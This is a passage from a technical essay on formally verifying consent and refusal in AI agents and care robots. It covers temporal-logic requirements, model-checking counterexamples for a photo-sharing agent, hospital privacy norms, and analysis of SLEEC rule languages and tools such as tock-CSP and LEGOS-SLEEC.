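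The case against dilemmas is a little too strong. Brakes do fail, and consent can also create dilemmas, such as when a patient refuses treatment that would save somebody else from infection. Singh allows for this by asking designers to minimise the risk that an agent faces a quandary when it gives or receives consent. But an agent that shares pictures will need Bob's permission far more often than it will face a dilemma like the runaway tram.

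### Giving, obtaining and respecting consent

Singh cites the 2016 aircraft proofs and the certification framework as examples of the formal reasoning that consent now needs. The challenge is to verify that agents "provide consent where needed", do not give it where nobody needs it, and do not act as though others had agreed when they have not. "Provide" here means giving consent, but Alice's agent has to obtain it. In a later summary of the paper, Singh asks for both. That makes three duties:

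- Giving: if Bob has an agent that answers for him, it should agree only to what he has authorised.
- Obtaining: Alice's agent should ask Bob before posting a picture of him, and should not bother him about pictures that do not concern him.
- Respecting: if Bob says no, Alice's agent should not post the picture.

An agent might ask for consent every time and then ignore the answers, or respect every refusal but agree to anything on its own user's behalf. Giving consent is already a practical problem because, as Kadaboina (2026) points out in *Anumati*, agents accept other services' terms for people without any proof that the terms were understood.

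### A state of mind or a message?

Engineers need to know what counts as consent before they can verify any of these duties. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that saying "yes" is only evidence of it. The rival view is that consent requires communication, or at least an attempt at it.

In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) tests the two views with a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father does not want his son to become a thief, so he silently decides to allow it. Renzo argues that the father has consented, although the son still wrongs him by trying to steal. On the communication view, nothing the father does in front of the screen can count as consent.

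A program cannot read minds, so it has to rely on communication. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger argues that people are in much the same position. In one example, Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, for an operation he wants but does not strictly need. If her permission depended on his private intention, she could not be sure she had it even with his signature, and she might reasonably decline. Bolinger concludes that a clear signal of consent can give permission even if the person did not mean it. For this to hold, everyone in the community must be able to know what the signal means, and anyone who does not want to consent must be able to avoid giving it without undue burden.

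This account suits verification because a program can log signals. The conditions also exclude some signals that programs commonly accept. A pre-ticked box, for example, probably fails the first condition if many users never notice it. Bolinger adds that people should look for stronger evidence when a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the other party. Bob's smile for the camera is weak evidence that he wants the picture online, and asking him is easy.

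Even good evidence can be wrong. In another of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and reports having seen the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never did. The doctor who operates is blameless but still wrongs the patient, who is owed compensation. Singh takes a similar distinction from Alexander, between doing wrong by acting without consent and being culpable for acting without believing that one has it. The distinction matches two formulas:

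□(act ⇒ consent)

□(act ⇒ **B** consent).

The doctor satisfies the second but violates the first. As with the blood-sampling robot, a proof about an agent's program usually establishes only the second, so it shows at most that the agent is blameless.

*The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) questions whether a single account of consent has to be right. Engineers don't have to settle that debate, but they do have to specify which kind of consent their requirement means.

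### What a program could observe

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent. The last column of this table illustrates each one by applying it to an app that asks Bob about the picture.

| Criterion | What it requires | Could the app observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Bob communicates his consent | Yes, it can log his answer |
| Free will | Nobody coerces Bob | No, a threat made elsewhere leaves no trace in the app |
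| Truth | Bob's beliefs are true and complete | Partly; it knows what it told him, but not what he believes |
| Capacity | Bob is mentally fit to decide | Rarely; odd messages are weak evidence that he is not |
| Cognition | Bob believes and intends that he is consenting | Not directly; it could ask him to restate what he is agreeing to |
| Attention | Bob is using his mental faculties | Partly; an answer after half a second suggests he is not |
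| Statutes | Bob meets legal criteria, such as a minimum age | Yes, if it has reliable records |
| Power | Bob is not under the asker's control | Partly; it may know that Alice is his manager, but not that he owes her money |
| Honesty | The asker does not mislead Bob | Partly; it can check its own request, but not what Alice told him in person |

Honesty is unusual among the criteria because it depends partly on the agent's own behaviour. If the app tells Bob that only ten friends will see the picture, an engineer can try to prove that the app never shows it to anyone else. Most of the other criteria depend on Bob's mind or his life outside the app.

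Singh classifies truth under Bob's state of mind in the paper but under the facts of the matter in the summary. This affects what an engineer would check. The app can compare its request with what it is about to do, but Bob may have misunderstood an accurate request. Singh accepts that a program cannot measure some criteria with a sensor or ask about them directly, and would need an extensive conversation with the user to judge them.

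In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) examined which parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation a program can check from a log of a system's actions. They found that a program could check whether consent came before the data was used. They classed most of the law's conditions for valid consent, and its rules on children's consent, as requiring interpretation, and therefore a human auditor.

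### Three requirements in temporal logic

Singh's paper contains no formulas. The following three illustrate what an engineer could try to verify about obtaining and respecting consent. In them, "consent" is true from the moment a person agrees until they withdraw, and "needed" is true if the action requires their consent. The formula φ W ψ, read "φ unless ψ", means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does.

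1. Act only with consent where the action needs it: □(act ∧ needed ⇒ consent).
2. Ask only where the action needs consent: □(ask ⇒ needed).
3. After a refusal, do not act until the person consents: □(refuse ⇒ (¬act W consent)).

Where an action needs consent, the first formula already forbids it if somebody has refused, because somebody who has refused has not consented. The third formula also forbids it where consent is not needed. Suppose the picture shows Bob's front garden from the street, and the app's rules do not require consent for gardens. If Bob objects anyway, the first formula allows the agent to post the picture and the third does not. As written, the third formula would also let Bob veto Alice's holiday pictures, in which he does not appear. To prevent this, a designer would have to count only refusals about matters that are Bob's to decide.

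It also matters how the agent works out whether an action needs consent. If its face recogniser misses Bob in the background, it will believe that nobody else is affected and post the picture. It would then satisfy a version of the first formula stated in terms of its beliefs, even though it never asked him.

An agent that never asks and never posts satisfies all three formulas. To rule it out, the designer could require that if Alice wants to post a picture that needs Bob's consent, the agent eventually asks him:

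□(wanted ∧ needed ⇒ ◇ask).

This lets the agent ask Bob again every morning, even after he has said no, because the picture still needs his consent. The designer would need to add a separate limit on repeated requests.

### Bob changes his mind

The next table models how the agent handles one picture. "Cleared" means the agent has read Bob's "yes" and is preparing to post. Bob can change his answer at any time before the picture appears.

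| State | Agent | Bob's answer | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | has the picture | none | 2 |
| 2 | has asked | none | 3, 4 |
| 3 | has asked | yes | 4, 5 |
| 4 | has asked | no | 3 |
| 5 | cleared | yes | 6, 7 |
| 6 | posts | yes | end |
| 7 | cleared | no | 5, 8 |
| 8 | posts | no | end |

A model checker would find the counterexample 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, in which the agent asks, Bob agrees, the agent reads his answer, Bob withdraws, and the agent posts the picture anyway. This run violates the first and third formulas. The second holds because the agent asks only once, about a picture that needs Bob's consent.

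*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) uses as a simple example the rule that consent must come before any use of a person's data. This rule would have missed the fault, because Bob did consent earlier. Arfelt and colleagues add a stricter rule that when consent is the legal basis for using data, the person must not have revoked it since giving it.

The robot at the red sign had a similar fault, which a second look at the sign fixed. Rereading Bob's answer would not be enough here, because if the agent then sends the picture as a separate step, he can still withdraw consent between the two. The robot's proof treated looking and entering as a single step, which is a poor assumption for messages sent over a network.

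A better repair moves the check to the server, where the picture is posted. The server stores Bob's answer, handles one message at a time, and accepts a picture only if the answer is "yes" at that moment. In the table, state 7 then leads to state 4 instead of 8, because the server rejects the picture and the agent goes back to waiting. A new search reaches states 1 to 7 and finds no violation. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) describes working tools of this kind, which intercept each attempted use of personal data and block it if the person has not consented or has revoked consent.

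They also warn that if the tool could create records of consent, it could satisfy such a rule without respecting anyone, by logging a "yes" from Bob whenever the agent tried to post. The tool must therefore be able to block actions but never to create consent. The photo model meets this requirement because only Bob can change his answer.

The proof now covers the answer on the server. If Bob taps "no" on a train without a signal, the server still has his "yes" and will post the picture. The model also ends when the picture appears. If Bob withdraws his consent the next day, the picture may have to come down, depending on whether his withdrawal is retroactive. *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) includes this distinction in its formal model.

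### Refusal as one concern among several

The third formula makes refusal absolute. An engineer could instead list "overriding a refusal" as a violation in an ethical policy like Ethan's, which ranks plans by their worst violations first. The agent would then override a refusal whenever every other plan ranked worse.

For example, suppose the policy rates the severity of disappointing the user at 1, overriding a refusal at 2 and risking a life at 3. Bob has refused to let anyone share his picture, and then goes missing on a mountain. Rescuers ask Alice's agent for a recent picture. Sending one overrides his refusal (2). Sending only a written description, or nothing at all, could delay the search and so risks his life (3). The agent therefore sends the picture, and most people would approve.

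The same policy is more troubling in a robot nurse. If a patient refuses an injection and every plan without it carries some risk to life, the robot injects the patient anyway. Even a very remote risk would be enough, because Ethan's labels do not record how likely a harm is.

Moving refusal to the top of the ranking almost solves this. The agent would then override a refusal only if every plan on its list did so. Doing nothing to the patient overrides no refusal, so the agent would respect a refusal whenever that option was on the list. But Ethan gets its emergency plans from an outside planner, which might leave that option out. An absolute rule would remove every plan that overrides a refusal before any ranking, and the agent would do nothing if no plans were left.

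The philosophical case for an absolute rule is that a duty is more than a strong reason. Renzo reports the philosopher Victor Tadros's view that duties constrain our reasoning by ruling options out. A doctor should not regard letting one patient die as an available way to get organs that would save five others. An agent that only ranks its options could still choose such an act if the alternatives looked bad enough. An absolute rule is also easier to verify. To prove that an agent never acts after a refusal, an engineer needs to check only what the agent does after refusals, whereas a proof about the ranking establishes little unless the planner has labelled all the plans correctly.

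Bolinger points out that things other than consent can make an act permissible. Taking your mug without asking could be right if it were necessary to save a life and only mildly inconvenienced you. An agent with an absolute rule against taking things without consent would not take the mug even to save a life.

These examples call for more than one rule, because the mug is property, the picture concerns privacy, and the doctor and the nurse would be acting on a person's body. A designer could make refusal absolute for a competent patient's own body and rank it against other considerations for minor uses of property or information. The designer could also treat silence differently from refusal, since an unconscious patient has not consented but may not have refused either. The first formula can allow for emergencies by setting "needed" to false, while the third still protects someone who refused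 in advance.

### Checking the whole system

The repair to the photo app changed the server but barely changed Alice's agent. Singh likewise divides the problem into two tasks for designers, specifying a sociotechnical system that minimizes unethical outcomes and specifying agents that follow its norms and respect their users' values.

Singh had already worked on a tool for the first task, *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019), which describes a system by its norms and mechanisms. A mechanism is a software control that makes an action possible or impossible, such as a password check. Desen translates the norms and mechanisms into a model for NuSMV, an existing model checker, and tests whether together they meet the stated requirements.

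The main case is a hospital that calls in outside physicians during a national emergency. Under US health privacy rules, physicians normally need a patient's consent before they share information with the family, but the rules waive this in emergencies. The model treats consent as a single true-or-false item and assumes that it is false in every emergency, because patients are in no condition to give it. Two of the requirements are

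AG ¬(¬consent ∧ share_third_party)

EF (emergency ∧ ¬consent ∧ share_family).

These formulas use a branching-time logic, in which A means "on every path" and E "on some path", while G and F mean "always" and "eventually". The first formula forbids sharing a patient's information with third parties without consent. The second requires that in an emergency it be possible to inform the family without consent. A hospital where nobody ever shared anything would satisfy the first formula but fail the second. The operators □ and ◇ describe what happens in every run, so they cannot directly require that something remain possible.

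In the first design, the hospital prohibited its physicians from sharing information with third parties, outside physicians or the family unless they had consent. This met the first requirement but failed the second, since it made no exception for emergencies. Kafalı and colleagues then allowed physicians to inform families and outside physicians in an emergency. That met the second requirement but violated the first, because the outside physicians could now pass the information on. Prohibiting them from doing so solved the problem.

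A check on the hospital's own physicians would have missed this leak, because they could follow all their rules while the information reached third parties through somebody else. The photo app has the same weakness. Alice's agent may post a picture only with Bob's consent and only to ten friends, but one of those friends can copy it and send it to anybody, so the system also needs a norm for the friends.

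Kafalı and colleagues also offer a design that replaces the first prohibition with a software block. As printed, the block stops all three kinds of sharing whenever consent is missing, with no exception for emergencies. The model assumes that consent is always missing in an emergency, so the block appears to prevent physicians from informing families when they must be able to under the second requirement. The block needs the same exception as the prohibition.

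The proof assumes that physicians are trustworthy and follow their norms. To see what happens when they do not, Kafalı and colleagues simulated a similar hospital in which its own physicians complied 90% of the time and outside physicians 70% or 90%. A design that relied on norms alone averaged 0.97 unauthorised disclosures. A mixed design, in which software blocked physicians from publishing patient information online and norms covered the rest, reduced this to 0.19. A design that relied on software alone had no disclosures, but the fewest residents survived on average, because the software was sometimes unavailable when a physician was treating a critically ill patient. The differences in survival between individual designs were not statistically significant, but the simulation illustrates why a designer might not want to enforce every norm with software.

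### When "yes" means very little

An app could pass all these checks even if its users click "I agree" without reading. Since the 1960s, computing has largely followed a doctrine called notice and choice, under which a company respects people's privacy if it discloses what it does with their information and asks them to agree. Singh agrees with critics of the doctrine that people cannot work out how companies will combine and analyse their data, and that they accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complicated and they have no power to negotiate. Singh also asks whether consent is right if it comes from a desperate person.

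Singh responds by demanding better consent, using the nine criteria. But the critics' complaints mostly concern truth and power, which a program can only partly observe. A proof that an agent never acts without consent could even make things worse if it made a meaningless click look like mathematically guaranteed consent.

Another response is to examine the terms as well as the agreement. Singh discusses the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who criticised John Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. If everyone who lives in a country counts as consenting, their consent can't show whether its government is legitimate. Pitkin thought that people should instead ask whether the government deserves obedience. One could similarly ask whether the app's terms are fair, regardless of what its users have clicked.

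Parts of that question are open to model checking. For instance, a designer could require that whenever the app asks Bob for consent, it remains possible for him to refuse and still use the app:

AG (asked ⇒ EF (refused ∧ uses_app)).

An app that locks out everyone who refuses would fail this test, but one that Bob's employer runs might pass it, even if Bob is sure that refusing would cost him his job.

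## Model-checking care-robot rules on assent and refusal, 2022–2026

Lawyers, ethicists and users often know more than engineers about when a robot should respect a refusal. In 2022 Beverley Townsend of York Law School and colleagues published a method for drawing up rules with these groups in something close to ordinary English. They called them SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule has a trigger, a response and sometimes exceptions. Computer scientists, mainly in York and Toronto, have since built tools that check such rules for mistakes and test robot designs against them.

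### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with the care robot whose user has fallen. They start from principles such as human autonomy, which are too abstract for a robot to act on, so they choose a concrete proxy for each. For autonomy, the proxy is assent. They match assent to a true-or-false reading from the robot's speech recogniser of whether the user agrees to a call, then write a rule that uses the reading. The reading covers only one of Singh's nine criteria for consent, whether the person has communicated agreement.

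The team next looks for situations in which the draft rule would do harm, and revises the rule. The standard example concerns a robot in a nursing home. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) takes it from Townsend's paper. If a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the resident is undressed, it should refuse and explain why. If the resident is undressed and also highly distressed, it should open them.

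Writing the rules can also change which capabilities a robot needs. The fall-detecting robot needed a way to find out whether its user assents, a requirement that arose only because the team had considered autonomy. If a team cannot find rules and capabilities that fit together, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot.

### The rule language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the language and give it an exact meaning in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. A rule refers to events, such as a fall, and to measures, such as whether the user assents. An event happens at a moment, while the robot can read a measure whenever it needs to. Exceptions to a rule begin with "unless" and are called defeaters.

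Their tool translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which describes a system by the events it can take part in next. An event called tock marks each unit of time, here one second. The translated rule waits for its trigger, enforces its response, then waits again. In the table, *c* is a condition on measures, R and S are responses, and *t* is a length of time.

| In the rule | Meaning | In tock-CSP |
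|---|---|---|
| then R | R must come next, with no deadline | R → Skip |
| then R within *t* | R must happen by the deadline | *t* ◀ (R → Skip) |
| then not R within *t* | R must not happen for this long | Wait(*t*) |
| then R within *t* otherwise S | if R has not happened in time, S becomes due | (R → Skip) ▵*t* S |
| unless *c* then S | if *c* is true, S replaces the response | if *c* then S, else the earlier response |
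| unless *c* | if *c* is true, no response is due | if *c* then Skip, else the earlier response |

Skip is the process that ends immediately, so it requires no action. If several defeaters are true, the last one listed applies. For example, a rule for a robot that helps people dress allows two minutes for the job, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees, and 60 seconds if it is below 17. At 15 degrees both exceptions are true, so the robot has 60 seconds.

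Two features of the language limit what a rule about refusal can express. First, every prohibition needs a time limit, because the designers did not want a rule to disable a capability permanently. A rule can therefore forbid a call for four minutes, but it cannot directly express the previous section's requirement that after a refusal the agent must not act until the person consents. Second, a rule checks the measures in its defeaters as soon as its trigger occurs, so if a fallen user refuses a call and asks for one 30 seconds later, the prohibition that began with the refusal continues.

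### Three checks

Two rules conflict if following both can leave the robot with no permitted way to continue. The tool runs the two rules as parallel processes that must agree on any event they share, and uses the FDR model checker to search for a point where they get stuck. In one example, a firefighting drone must return home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is below 25 degrees. Another rule forbids it to return for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR finds a run in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. The drone must then return home within 47 seconds, but the alarm rule still forbids it.

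A rule is redundant if another rule already guarantees it. "Sound the alarm within two seconds" makes "sound the alarm" redundant, for instance.

The third check is whether the robot's design complies with the rule. Engineers draw the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and existing software translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then searches for a sequence of events that the design can produce but the rule does not permit, ignoring events that do not appear in the rule.

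### The dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried all three checks on a design for a robot that helps a physically impaired person living alone to put on a coat or gown. The robot also opens the curtains and contacts a support service if the user falls. Five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering worked separately at first, then negotiated a set of 14 rules. The paper does not describe any of the experts as a user of such robots. The team added seven artificial rules to test more of the rule language.

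The tool found three conflicts and six redundancies, and the experts accepted all nine as genuine. The conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts removed or revised rules until 16 were left. The paper lists six removals, which would leave 15, so the list may include one rule twice. Only five of the 16 rules concerned things that the modelled robot could do, and the design satisfied four of these and broke one.

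For the firefighting drone, the tool found 8 conflicting and 22 redundant pairs among 17 rules. Two of the remaining rules applied to the design, which violated one of them.

The rule that the dressing robot broke, Rule 4, covers abandoned dressing. With shortened names, it is

when abandoned then retry agreed within 2 minutes otherwise (call unless not assent).

In the counterexample, the user falls and assents to a call, which the design requires the robot to complete within one minute. Then someone abandons the dressing, in a room at −2 degrees. Rule 4 now allows two minutes for an agreement to try again. The rule also blocks the call until those two minutes are up, because the call is one of the rule's events and is not yet due. The rule is meant to bring help, but here it prevents the robot from calling for help by the one-minute deadline.

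A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, so Getir Yaman and colleagues relaxed the design's deadline. But Rule 3, which covers falls, also requires a call within one minute. A slower design could satisfy Rule 4 and still break Rule 3, and the team does not report rechecking the design. It would be safer to change Rule 4 so that it never blocks a call.

The conflict check had passed Rules 3 and 4 as compatible because the two processes are never completely stuck. If the user agrees to try again within the minute, Rule 4 is satisfied and stops blocking the call. But somebody lying on the floor is unlikely to agree to carry on dressing, and the check does not distinguish events that the robot controls from events that it does not, such as the user's agreement.

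### How long the checks take

The tool compares rules two at a time and skips pairs that have no events in common, so it needed to check only 49 of the 210 pairs formed by the 21 rules. Checking those pairs for conflicts and redundancies took at most 2,300 seconds on a large server. Checking the design against four of the relevant rules took 863 seconds.

Long deadlines are the main obstacle to checking larger problems, because every measure can change at every tock and each extra second multiplies the possibilities. The team reran the checks with every deadline multiplied by two, four and eight. Doubling the deadlines raised the longest total time to 5,517 seconds, and quadrupling them raised it to 19,123, more than five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

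Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest a longer time step. The dressing rule's limits of 120, 90 and 60 seconds are all multiples of 30, so a 30-second tock would reduce the longest from 120 steps to four. This helps less when a rule set mixes very different timescales. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a robot reads its sensors several times a second, whereas a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks. A week contains 604,800 one-second tocks.

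### What "unless" does to a refusal

Rule 3 is the dressing robot's main rule about assent. With shortened names, it is

when fall then call within 1 minute unless not assent unless emergency.

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot must call after a fall but, outside an emergency, needs the user's assent. Under their semantics, however, the rule means something different. Its two defeaters have no response, so both become Skip. If the user refuses, the robot no longer has to call, but nothing forbids it from calling, so a robot that phoned for help after every refusal would satisfy the rule. In an emergency, the last defeater takes precedence and again removes the duty to call, even if the user has agreed, so a robot that did nothing for a fallen user would also satisfy the rule.

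Other work on the language supports the first of these readings. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, turn a single defeater without a response into an extra condition on the trigger, so the rule does not apply when the defeater is true. Troquard and colleagues give a linguistic argument. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will be absent if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she may attend remotely from there. Listeners infer her absence from the sentence, which does not state it. By the same argument, "call unless the user refuses" does not state that the robot must not call if the user refuses.

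The second reading depends on whose semantics we use. Troquard and colleagues treat each later "unless" as an exception to the one before it. If the user assents, the first exception is false, so the second has no effect and the robot must call. The table applies both versions to Rule 3 and compares them with the explanation in the text.

| User assents | Emergency | As explained | In tock-CSP | In Troquard's version |
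|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | must call | must call | must call |
| no | no | must not call | may call | may call |
| yes | yes | must call | may call | must call |
| no | yes | must call | may call | may call |

Only the first row is the same throughout. The design passed the check on Rule 3, but this proves very little about refusal, since the rule permits calls that the user has refused. As described, the design calls only if the user assents. The description mentions no exception for emergencies, and the check could not have exposed the lack of one as a fault, because the rule requires nothing in an emergency.

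A rule that matched the explanation would have to spell out all three responses:

when fall then call within 1 minute unless not assent then not call within 10 minutes unless emergency then call within 1 minute.

The ten minutes are arbitrary, but the language requires some limit. The experts had already written their curtain rule in this way. It ends with "unless" the user is more than moderately distressed, and then repeats that the robot must open the curtains.

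### A refusal and a fire

The draft rule for the fall-detecting robot explicitly prohibits it from calling in the first four minutes after a fall if the user does not assent. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot may be unable to obey both rules.

Calinescu and colleagues write that the rules clash if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. They also give the length of the prohibition as four minutes in their table of rules and three in the text. The exact times are easy to work out. Let the fall happen at minute 0 and the alarm at minute *t*, with *t* negative if the alarm comes first. Let the prohibition last *b* minutes. The robot must call by minute *t* + 2 and may not call before minute *b*, so the rules clash if

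−2 < *t* < *b* − 2.

For negative *t*, this assumes that the robot has not yet called when the user falls.

| Prohibition | Alarm after the fall | Alarm before the fall, no call yet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (table of rules) | clash if less than 2 minutes after | clash if less than 2 minutes before |
| 3 minutes (text) | clash if less than 1 minute after | clash if less than 2 minutes before |
| 1 minute (revised rule) | no clash | clash if between 1 and 2 minutes before |

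The three minutes in the text are therefore too long on either reading. If the alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot has until minute 4.5 to call, and even the longer prohibition ends at minute 4. If the prohibition ends exactly at the call deadline, whether the robot can still call depends on the tool. It can in tock-CSP, but not in the semantics that Feng and colleagues use, where the prohibition includes its end point.

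Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the prohibition to one minute. This removes the clash whenever the alarm follows the fall, but a clash is still possible if the alarm comes first. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has not called after 90 seconds, and the user then falls and refuses. The robot has 30 seconds left to report the fire but may not call for the next 60 seconds. The drone's battery rule failed in the same way, with the duty first and the prohibition second, so FDR should find this clash too.

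The shorter prohibition also has a cost. It applies to every user who refuses, including all those whose homes are not on fire, and after one minute the robot may call against their wishes. A more targeted repair would add a last defeater to the fall rule:

unless smoke detected then call within 2 minutes.

The new defeater covers an alarm that sounds before the fall but not one that sounds afterwards, because the rule checks the measure only when the user falls. A complete repair therefore also needs the prohibition to last less than two minutes. The language has no way to cancel a prohibition once it has begun, so a longer refusal would conflict with the smoke rule.

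Calinescu and colleagues propose adding a guardrail to the robot's software that blocks the call after a refusal unless the smoke rule applies. This would resolve the clash, but the smoke rule's priority is set only in the guardrail, so anyone who reads or checks the revised rules alone will miss it. Blocking actions during operation is generally called *runtime enforcement*. It is also the subject of *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which belongs with the later work on running agents.

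### The user who cannot answer

The draft rule's other flaw is that it does not account for an unconscious user, who cannot assent. The measure for assent has only two values, but the user can be in at least three states: agreeing, refusing and not answering. The rule counts both refusing and not answering as "not assent", so the robot must not call for help whether the user has said "leave me alone" or has stopped breathing.

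The revised rule uses a second measure to limit the prohibition to responsive users. To read this measure, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

| User's state at the fall | Draft rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive, refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
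| Unresponsive | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive, but gives no clear answer | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |

The last row remains a problem. A user who has had a stroke may be responsive, looking at the robot and groaning, but unable to agree or refuse. For a minute, the rule forbids the robot from calling. After that, it allows a call but never requires one.

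The timing of the readings causes a similar problem. Suppose the user refuses at the moment of the fall and loses consciousness 30 seconds later. The rule uses the reading taken at the fall, "responsive", and imposes no duty afterwards. It would apply again only if the robot detected the person on the floor as a new event. A designer could add a separate rule that requires a call whenever a fallen user stops responding.

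Under the revised rule, the robot will call an ambulance for an unresponsive person even if that person decided in advance, while competent, that nobody should call one. The rule does not take earlier refusals into account, though some users would want it to.

The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe for the revised rule reintroduces the original flaw. As worded, it prevents the call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger such as the smoke alarm applies, with no exception for an unresponsive user. A robot built to that description would again fail to call for an unconscious user. A compliance check on the finished software could catch this, since the revised rule requires the call.

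### Checking the whole set of rules

No comparison of two rules would have revealed the unresponsive user's problem, since the fault lies in a single rule. To find it, one has to compare the rules with what the robot is for. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool developed in Toronto, does this. It translates the whole set of rules into a form of first-order logic and asks a solver whether any sequence of events satisfies the formula. Feng and colleagues use it for several kinds of problem:

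- a rule that can never apply without breaking some rule;
- a rule that leads to an unavoidable violation in particular situations, such as a refusal followed by a smoke alarm;
- a rule that the others already guarantee;
- a set of rules that rules out something the robot must be able to do;
- a set of rules that permits something the robot must never do.

For the last two, someone has to write down the desired or feared behaviour. In one example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot can follow both rules, and neither makes the other redundant. But together they require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with a fallen user for half an hour. LEGOS-SLEEC reports this once someone has entered staying for half an hour as a purpose.

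The result depends on how the purpose is written. An analyst looking for the flaw in the fall rule might check whether the robot can ever call for help when a person is unresponsive on the floor. The solver could return a case in which the unresponsive person assents, because nothing in the rules excludes it. The analyst has to recognize that an unconscious person cannot agree, and add the condition that the person does not assent. The solver can then show that the call is impossible.

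The check for feared behaviour would be useful for the dressing robot. The robot is designed to open the curtains after a fall, and none of the published rules prevents this when the user is undressed. The curtain rule applies only when somebody asks the robot to open them. Checks for conflicts, redundancies and compliance would miss this problem, but an analyst who listed "curtains opened after a fall while the user is undressed" as a concern would find it straight away.

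Redundancy can also involve more than two rules. Feng and colleagues give three rules about a request to open the curtains while the user is dressed:

1. The robot must open them within 30 minutes.
2. The robot must signal that it will open them.
3. After the signal, the robot must open them within 20 minutes.

The second and third rules together make the first redundant, which comparing the rules in pairs would not show. The example depends on LEGOS-SLEEC treating a response without a time limit as due at once, so the signal comes immediately. In tock-CSP the same wording sets no deadline, so the robot could postpone the signal forever without breaking the rule. A team that moves its rules from one tool to the other would have to add explicit limits.

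Pairwise checking also has advantages. The dressing robot's experts liked it because they found problems across a large set of rules overwhelming. Getir Yaman and colleagues also chose tock-CSP because it can compare a design with the rules, while LEGOS-SLEEC examines only the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC's check for situational conflicts is incomplete. Every conflict it reports is real, but it does not cover some that arise through chains of rules, so a clean result does not prove there are none.

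Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine systems, including the fall-detecting robot, a dressing robot and the DAISY triage system, and found 62 problems in the 233 rules. The eight people who wrote the rules, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, were also co-authors of the paper, so the study gives little evidence of how outsiders would manage with the tool. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report 40 problems in what appear to be the same 233 rules, but don't explain the difference.

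Early users found the tool's reports hard to read. For the clash between the refusal and the smoke alarm, it listed the values of 15 measures, but readers needed only three. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. In a small trial, a philosopher, a doctor, a psychologist and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed. When the rules permitted a feared behaviour, the new version listed rules that might need changing. Lists of four or fewer suggestions were helpful, but a list of nine was little better than the whole rule set.

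### Rules as ordinary logic

Troquard and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into something simpler still, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Their aim is for the robot to work out its duties as it goes along. Let *a* mean that the resident asks for the curtains to be opened, *d* that the resident is dressed and *h* that the resident is highly distressed. The duties are *o*, to open the curtains, *n*, not to open them, and *s*, to explain why. The curtain rule becomes

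(*a* ∧ *d* ⇒ *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* ⇒ *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* ⇒ *o*).

The robot adds its observations and runs a SAT solver, a standard program for such formulas, to find which duties follow. If an undressed resident who is not highly distressed asks, the duties are *n* and *s*. Deciding whether a duty follows is co-NP-complete, as is judging a plan by double effect, but SLEEC rule sets are usually small enough that this matters little.

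The translation leaves out time, so it cannot represent a four-minute prohibition or be used to find the range of alarm times that cause a clash. It also treats the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them as unrelated statements, so if one rule produced *o* and another produced *n*, the solver would accept both. To detect such conflicts, an engineer would have to add ¬(*o* ∧ *n*) and a similar formula for every other pair of opposite duties.

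Troquard and colleagues also show how to write the rules in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two logic programming languages. In their programs, anything not recorded as true counts as false. If no entry records that the resident is dressed, the robot concludes that the resident is undressed. Even without a rule about silence, the programmer's choice to record agreement or refusal therefore determines how the robot treats a user who has not answered. If the program records who has agreed, that user counts as not having agreed, so a robot that must not call without agreement will not call. If it records who has refused, the same user counts as not having refused, so a robot that must call unless the user refuses will call.

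In the paper's other example, an office serves people in order of their ticket numbers. A blind visitor may go ahead of someone with an earlier number only if the visitor has asked for priority and the other person has agreed to give it. If either the request or the agreement is not recorded, the order stays the same. This is a sensible default because waiting a little longer does nobody serious harm.

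### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

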